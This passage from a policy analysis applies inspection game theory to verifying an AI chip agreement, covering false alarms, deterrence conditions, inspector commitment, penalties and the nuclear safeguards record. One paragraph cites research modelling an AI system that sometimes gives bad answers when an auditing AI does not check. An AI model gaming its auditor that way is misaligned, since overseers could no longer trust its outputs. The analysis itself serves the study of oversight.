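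The larger sample in the fourth step matters because the parties can't estimate the size of the violation well from a single altered chip. If a sample of 230 contains one altered chip, the 90% confidence interval for the number of altered chips in the population runs from about 200 to 20,000. The low end could be a few bad wafers, while the high end is twice the violation size.

### What a false alarm costs

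The direct costs depend on how inspectors respond. Imaging another 230 chips would cost about $18 million at the prices assumed earlier, including the value of the chips destroyed. Holding one lot of 1,500 chips would delay $45 million in shipments, while stopping the producer's entire output would delay about $580 million in shipments each week. Inspectors should therefore start by holding only the affected lot, and the agreement could compensate producers for sound chips that a laboratory destroys.

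After a false alarm, a producer may have to reveal circuit layouts and factory records that it would normally keep secret in order to clear its name. A rival state could benefit from raising false alarms for this reason, which is a reason to require confirmation from a second laboratory before demanding the most sensitive records. Diplomatic damage is also hard to undo, because a government that has publicly accused another of cheating may find it difficult to accept an innocent explanation, and the accused government may restrict inspections in response. False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because honest producers suffer from them too.

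Frequent false alarms can also teach inspectors to dismiss real ones. Suppose inspectors check 100 producers, one of which is cheating. With a 90% false alarm probability, they will get about 90 alarms, at most one of them real. Reducing that probability to 5% leaves about six alarms, one of them probably real, and inspectors can investigate all six properly. If inspectors ignored half of all alarms, a plan with a 90% chance of detecting cheating would in practice have a 45% chance.

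### How false alarms change the best inspection criterion

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied how an inspector should balance false alarms against missed violations over a series of inspections. The inspector first announces a test procedure and must follow it. The other side then decides whether to comply and, if not, how to spread a violation of fixed size over the series. The game ends at the first alarm, true or false.

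If neither side cares when an alarm comes, only two probabilities matter: α, the chance of a false alarm at any point in the series, and β, the chance of missing the violation altogether. For a given α, the inspector should choose the procedure that makes β as low as possible against the violator's best plan. The inspector can do this without knowing how much either side gains or loses from each outcome. That is a considerable advantage because, as Avenhaus and Okada note, even rough ranges for those values are often impossible to estimate.

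The values matter only when the inspector chooses α itself. If the violator loses b when caught, gains d when it escapes and loses f from a false alarm, the best α satisfies

(b + d) × β(α) + f × α = b

Here β(α) is the lowest β that the inspector can guarantee for that α. The inspected party then does equally well by complying or cheating, and in Avenhaus and Okada's solution it complies. Suppose a producer loses ten times as much from being caught as from a false alarm, and gains as much from successful cheating as it loses from being caught. The inspector can then let β rise to almost 50%. In the earlier example, where the inspector measured the power draw of 35 chips, this would reduce the false alarm probability from 5% to below 0.2%.

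In this model an alarm is final, with no second test or investigation. When the model is applied to chips, α should therefore be the chance that a false alarm survives the whole confirmation process. Using the error rate of the first test instead would make inspectors far too reluctant to raise an alarm.

The best criterion changes if the inspector wants to catch a violation early and the violator wants to delay detection. Avenhaus and Okada study this problem for a series of inspections with no fixed end. They show that the inspector can use two average run lengths instead of α and β when the effect of delay is small enough for a simple approximation. The first is the average number of inspections before an alarm when the other side complies, and the second is the average number when it cheats. The inspector fixes the first and makes the second as short as possible against the violator's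 best plan.

In the simplest case, where inspections are independent and the violation is the same size each time, the average number of inspections to the first alarm is 1/α for a compliant producer and 1/(1 − β) for a violating one, where α and β are the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed violation per inspection. Suppose an inspector tests 20 chips a month with a test that catches every altered chip and wrongly flags 0.022% of sound ones. A compliant producer would wait about 19 years on average for a false alarm. If 1% of each month's chips were altered, the first alarm would come after about five and a half months on average. The prohibited training run would take about 230 days even if the producer had all 10,000 altered chips from the start, so the alarm would usually come before the run was complete.

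## Judging whether the plan deters cheating

According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter a violation when the inspected party can expect to gain less from cheating than from complying. A plan with a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 altered chips might therefore fail to deter a producer that expects a very large advantage from cheating, while a much weaker plan might deter one with little to gain.

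### The condition for compliance

Suppose the producer gains g if it cheats and escapes, and loses L if inspectors catch it. If it complies, it has a probability a of suffering a false alarm, which costs it e. With a detection probability of p, the producer's average results are

cheating: (1 − p) × g − p × L

complying: −a × e

Complying is better when

p > (g + a × e) ÷ (g + L)

This is the condition that Avenhaus and Okada use to choose a false alarm probability, rearranged to show the detection probability. p should count only alarms that end in a finding against the producer, because a cheating producer that explains away an alarm has not been caught. It should also be the producer's own estimate, since a producer that wrongly thinks it can fool the test will not be deterred.

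Without false alarms, the condition simplifies to g/L < p/(1 − p). A 90% chance of detection therefore deters a producer whose gain is less than nine times its loss, and a 50% chance deters only if the gain is smaller than the loss. For the hypothetical example, with a perfect test:

| Detection probability | Gain must be less than | Approximate number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × the loss | 70 |
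| 90% | 9 × the loss | 230 |
| 99% | 99 × the loss | 460 |
| 99.9% | 999 × the loss | 690 |

Every 230 additional tests multiply the gain that the plan can deter by about ten, but the lower rows depend on the producer believing that the tests can detect its alteration. If the producer believes there is a 5% chance that they cannot detect it at all, no number of tests will deter a gain of more than 19 times the loss.

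False alarms raise the detection probability needed for deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. If a producer would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose by being caught, a 50% detection probability is enough when there are no false alarms. If a false alarm harms this producer half as much as being caught, perhaps by halting shipments for months, a 5% false alarm probability raises the requirement only to about 51%. A 90% false alarm probability, the figure for the unconfirmed test described earlier, raises it to 72.5%. An honest producer would then lose, on average, 45% as much as a caught cheat, and might leave the agreement, an option the formula leaves out.

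### When the inspector can choose whether to inspect

The formula treats p as fixed, but an inspector that expects compliance may skip an inspection to save money. *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries* criticises earlier models for assuming that a firm faces a fixed chance of being caught, when that chance depends on what the regulator finds worthwhile.

The simplest game that allows for this gives each side two choices. Assume that an inspection costs the inspector 1 and always reveals cheating. Undetected cheating costs the inspector 20. Detected cheating still costs it 10, because the agreement has failed to prevent a violation, plus 1 for the inspection. The producer gains 10 if it escapes and loses 10 if the inspector catches it. Each cell gives the inspector's result first:

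| | Producer complies | Producer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −11, −10 |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |

The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which the producer chooses at random whether to comply, the inspector chooses at random whether to inspect, and neither can do better by changing its probabilities. Fixed choices are unstable because one side always has a reason to switch. If the producer always complies, the inspector would rather not inspect. If the inspector never inspects, the producer will cheat, which makes inspection worthwhile again.

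In equilibrium, each side's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its two options. If the inspector inspects half the time, cheating gives the producer an average of zero, the same as complying. An inspection costs 1 and reduces the damage by 10 if the producer is cheating, so the inspector is indifferent when the chance of cheating is one in ten. The inspector therefore inspects 50% of the time, the producer cheats 10% of the time, and the inspector loses 2 on average.

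### Why heavier penalties may not reduce cheating

If the producer's loss rises from 10 to 90, the producer still cheats 10% of the time, because that rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs, which have not changed. But the inspector now needs to inspect only 10% of the time, instead of 50%, to make the producer indifferent between cheating and complying. Cheating therefore succeeds 90% of the time instead of 50%, and the overall chance of an undetected violation rises from 5% to 9%.

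Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, studied crime as a game of this kind between criminals and the police. *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries* similarly finds that, under a wide range of conditions, larger fines leave a firm's behaviour unchanged and make the agency less active. Cheaper inspection does reduce cheating in this model. Halving the cost of inspection would halve the rate of cheating to 5%.

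The same structure appears in a model of AI training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse one AI system that produces answers and another that decides whether to audit them. In their mixed equilibrium, the penalty for bad answers affects only how often the auditor checks, while the auditor's rewards and costs determine how often the answers are good. They also point out that the equilibrium is not generally stable when both sides adjust gradually. If inspectors and producers adjusted gradually too, they might never settle at the calculated rates.

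Other researchers dispute how far the penalty result applies to real offenders. Pradiptyo's *Does Punishment Matter?* (2007) rebuilt Tsebelis's game with payoffs based on empirical studies and found that severe punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the result as a paradox that undermines deterrence policy and re-examines it with evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful behaviour spreads through a population.

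For a chip agreement, the most important assumption is that the inspector can inspect less whenever the producer seems likely to comply, a freedom that an agreement can remove.

### Announcing the plan and sticking to it

The game theorist Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better by publicly committing to a probability of inspection, an approach called inspector leadership. In the example with a penalty of 10, suppose the inspector commits to inspecting 51% of the time. The producer would lose 0.2 on average by cheating, so it complies. The inspector then loses an average of 0.51 to inspections and nothing to violations, compared with a loss of 2 in the mixed equilibrium.

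When the inspector makes a binding commitment, the producer stops cheating, even though inspections are almost exactly as frequent as in the original game. In that game, the inspector has a reason to inspect only because the producer occasionally cheats. If the producer always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting. The commitment keeps inspections going even when there is no cheating.

Heavier penalties also become useful. With a penalty of 90, the inspector could commit to inspecting only 11% of the time and the producer would still comply. A heavier penalty reduced inspections in the mixed equilibrium too, but there the producer still cheated some of the time.

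In theory, exactly 50% is enough in the first case. The producer is then indifferent between cheating and complying, but von Stengel shows that complying is its only equilibrium response, because otherwise the inspector could secure compliance by raising the probability very slightly. A real inspector would want a much larger margin, because it can only guess at the producer's gain and loss.

Avenhaus and colleagues describe leadership as a natural fit for inspection games, and Avenhaus and Okada note that various international safeguards systems use it. Leadership also helps to justify the sampling plans described earlier, which assume that the producer will cheat and, to deter it from doing so, maximize the chance of detection. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on data verification, acknowledges that this assumption looks odd when the inspected party nearly always complies.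 It argues that the more general analysis, in which the inspector announces its strategy, supports the same results.

The announcement deters cheating only if the producer believes it. After several years without a violation, inspections will look like a waste of money, and a government may want to cut them. If the producer expects the rate to fall from 51% to 40%, cheating will bring it an average gain of 2. A modest budget cut could therefore remove the deterrent.

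One remedy is to stop leaving the decision to inspect up to the inspector. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a randomising device that triggers inspections with a probability the other side can verify, and suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspection. For chips, the public random draws described earlier would serve as this device. The parties could also pay for several years of testing in advance and publish the number of chips tested, so that everyone would notice a shortfall.

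Commitment doesn't help once the inspector has no inspections left. In von Stengel's version with several periods, the producer complies while any inspections remain and cheats freely once they run out. In the earlier game with two batches and one visit, the producer would cheat in this way one time in three. A plan for chips should therefore never let the producer know that testing has finished for the year.

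*Commitment versus Flexibility* considers offenders who break a rule before the authority decides how to enforce it. A state could do this by openly disabling its governance features and starting a prohibited training run. The announced sampling rate would then no longer matter, because the other parties would already know of the violation and would have to decide how to respond.

### Unknown payoffs and decisive advantages

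In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, Okada observes that judging deterrence requires political quantities as well as technical ones. Outsiders don't know how much a government would value a secret AI model, and the government has good reason not to tell them.

Even without an estimate of the gain, the inspector can use the formula to find the largest gain that the plan would deter, then ask political leaders whether the real gain might be larger. If they disagree about whether the gain is five or 20 times the loss, the inspector can plan for 20. That requires a detection probability of just over 95% and about 303 perfect tests, 73 more than the original plan. Even at the prices assumed earlier for destructive imaging, the extra tests would cost only about $6 million.

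A state that expects a decisive advantage from cheating is harder to deter. If its leaders believed that a secret model would make them too powerful for any rival to challenge, they might risk almost any penalty. They might also expect to escape the penalty, since a dominant state could ignore sanctions. Deterring them would require a detection probability so close to 100% that small doubts about the test or the inspectors would be enough to make cheating seem worthwhile.

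But such a gain is far from certain. Ten thousand chips are about 0.05% of the world's stock of frontier AI chips, so a secret run on them would bring a decisive advantage only if other states were holding back much larger resources or the cheating state had much better algorithms. Other states could stop holding back once they learned of the violation. Early detection might therefore deter cheating by reducing the expected gain, even if no penalty was large enough to do so.

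### Late detection and missing punishment

The compliance condition assumes that a producer caught cheating gets none of the gain. That is reasonable if inspectors find altered chips at the factory, but perhaps not if they find them in a data centre after a training run. The inspectors could confiscate the chips, but the producer might already have copied the trained model elsewhere.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* models this with a critical time, the longest delay before detection that still meets the agreement's objectives. If the producer keeps its full gain whenever detection is late, a 90% chance of detection deters gains of less than nine times the loss when all detections come in time, about 1.6 times when half do, and 0.9 times when none do. In the hypothetical example, 10,000 recent chips would need about 230 days for the prohibited run, and testing, confirmation and a political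 response all have to fit into that period.

Proof of cheating may also bring no punishment. Baker recounts that the IAEA's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later acquired nuclear weapons. In Syria, the IAEA concluded that a destroyed building had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Syria was in a civil war by then, and no extensive diplomacy followed.

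Sometimes the available response to cheating also hurts the accuser. The United States concluded that Russia had tested a missile prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and eventually withdrew from the treaty, which freed both sides from its limits. A state considering whether to cheat on a chip agreement might expect its rivals to hesitate to withdraw from it.

Suppose a producer believes that a proven violation has only a 50% chance of bringing any penalty, and that it can otherwise keep its gain. A 90% chance of detection then amounts to a 45% chance of a penalty, which deters only gains of less than about 0.8 times the loss. More tests would help very little, because even certain detection would deter only gains smaller than the loss. The parties would do better to agree on automatic penalties than to buy more tests.

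Loss of chip supply is a promising penalty because suppliers can impose it without force. At the assumed price of $30,000 each, the producer's million accelerators bring in $30 billion a year, while 10,000 altered ones would sell for $300 million. A commercial producer would risk a lot for a small part of its business, unless someone paid it far more than the market price to cheat. A state that imports its chips would also find it harder to replace failed ones or expand its secret project. The threat is much weaker against a state with its own advanced factories. Carrying it out would also cost suppliers sales, so they may be tempted to forgive a large customer. They would need to commit to the penalty in advance, for the same reason that inspectors need to commit to inspections.

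Repeated inspection also helps. Altered chips may stay in use for years, and a second independent round with a 90% chance of finding them would raise the overall chance from 90% to 99%. The plan could then deter gains of up to 99 times the loss, if the second round came early enough to stop the violation and the same weakness in the test did not affect both rounds. Repetition also raises the loss, because a producer caught this year may give up many years of trade. That future trade matters less to a government that expects to lose power soon, or that thinks one successful training run will settle the competition.

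### What the nuclear record can show

The best evidence on deterrence is the nuclear record. Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility in about 50 years of comprehensive safeguards. Yet he cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four of them, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, did so by building secret facilities.

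Their choice shows a limit of the compliance condition, which compares cheating at a declared site only with complying. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how perceived failures in Iraq and North Korea helped turn researchers' attention to the links between the technical and political sides of verification.

Baker's review ends in early 2023, so it cannot show that the record is still clean in 2026. Iran is the main reason for caution. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in the following months the IAEA could not verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. This loss of access leaves a gap in the record at the kind of declared site where Baker had found no violations, though it is not evidence of diversion.

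Even a perfect record would not show how much sampling contributed to it. Inspectors also use seals and cameras and check the design of each plant, while intelligence agencies look for secret sites. A state that stays honest at a declared plant may be responding to any of these, or may never have wanted a bomb. States also choose whether to join the treaty, so those that most wanted nuclear weapons may have stayed outside it.

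The number of states that did want weapons is also small. If each of the seven had had a 30% chance of trying to divert declared material, there would have been about an 8% chance that none tried. Some may also have had too little declared material to be worth diverting.

Successful diversions might also have gone unnoticed, although Baker gives reasons to think that few nuclear programmes stay secret for long. States that want prestige or deterrence have a motive to announce their weapons, and new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors did.

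To isolate the effect of sampling, researchers would need to compare similar plants with different detection probabilities. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection with the most sensitive material and accepts less elsewhere. The plants with the highest targets therefore also hold the material that would most tempt a diverter, so a simple comparison could make effective inspections look ineffective. An agreement on chips could produce better evidence by randomly assigning different sampling rates to similar production lines, all above the minimum needed for deterrence. But if every producer complied, the experiment would show only that the lowest rate had been enough or that nobody had wanted to cheat.
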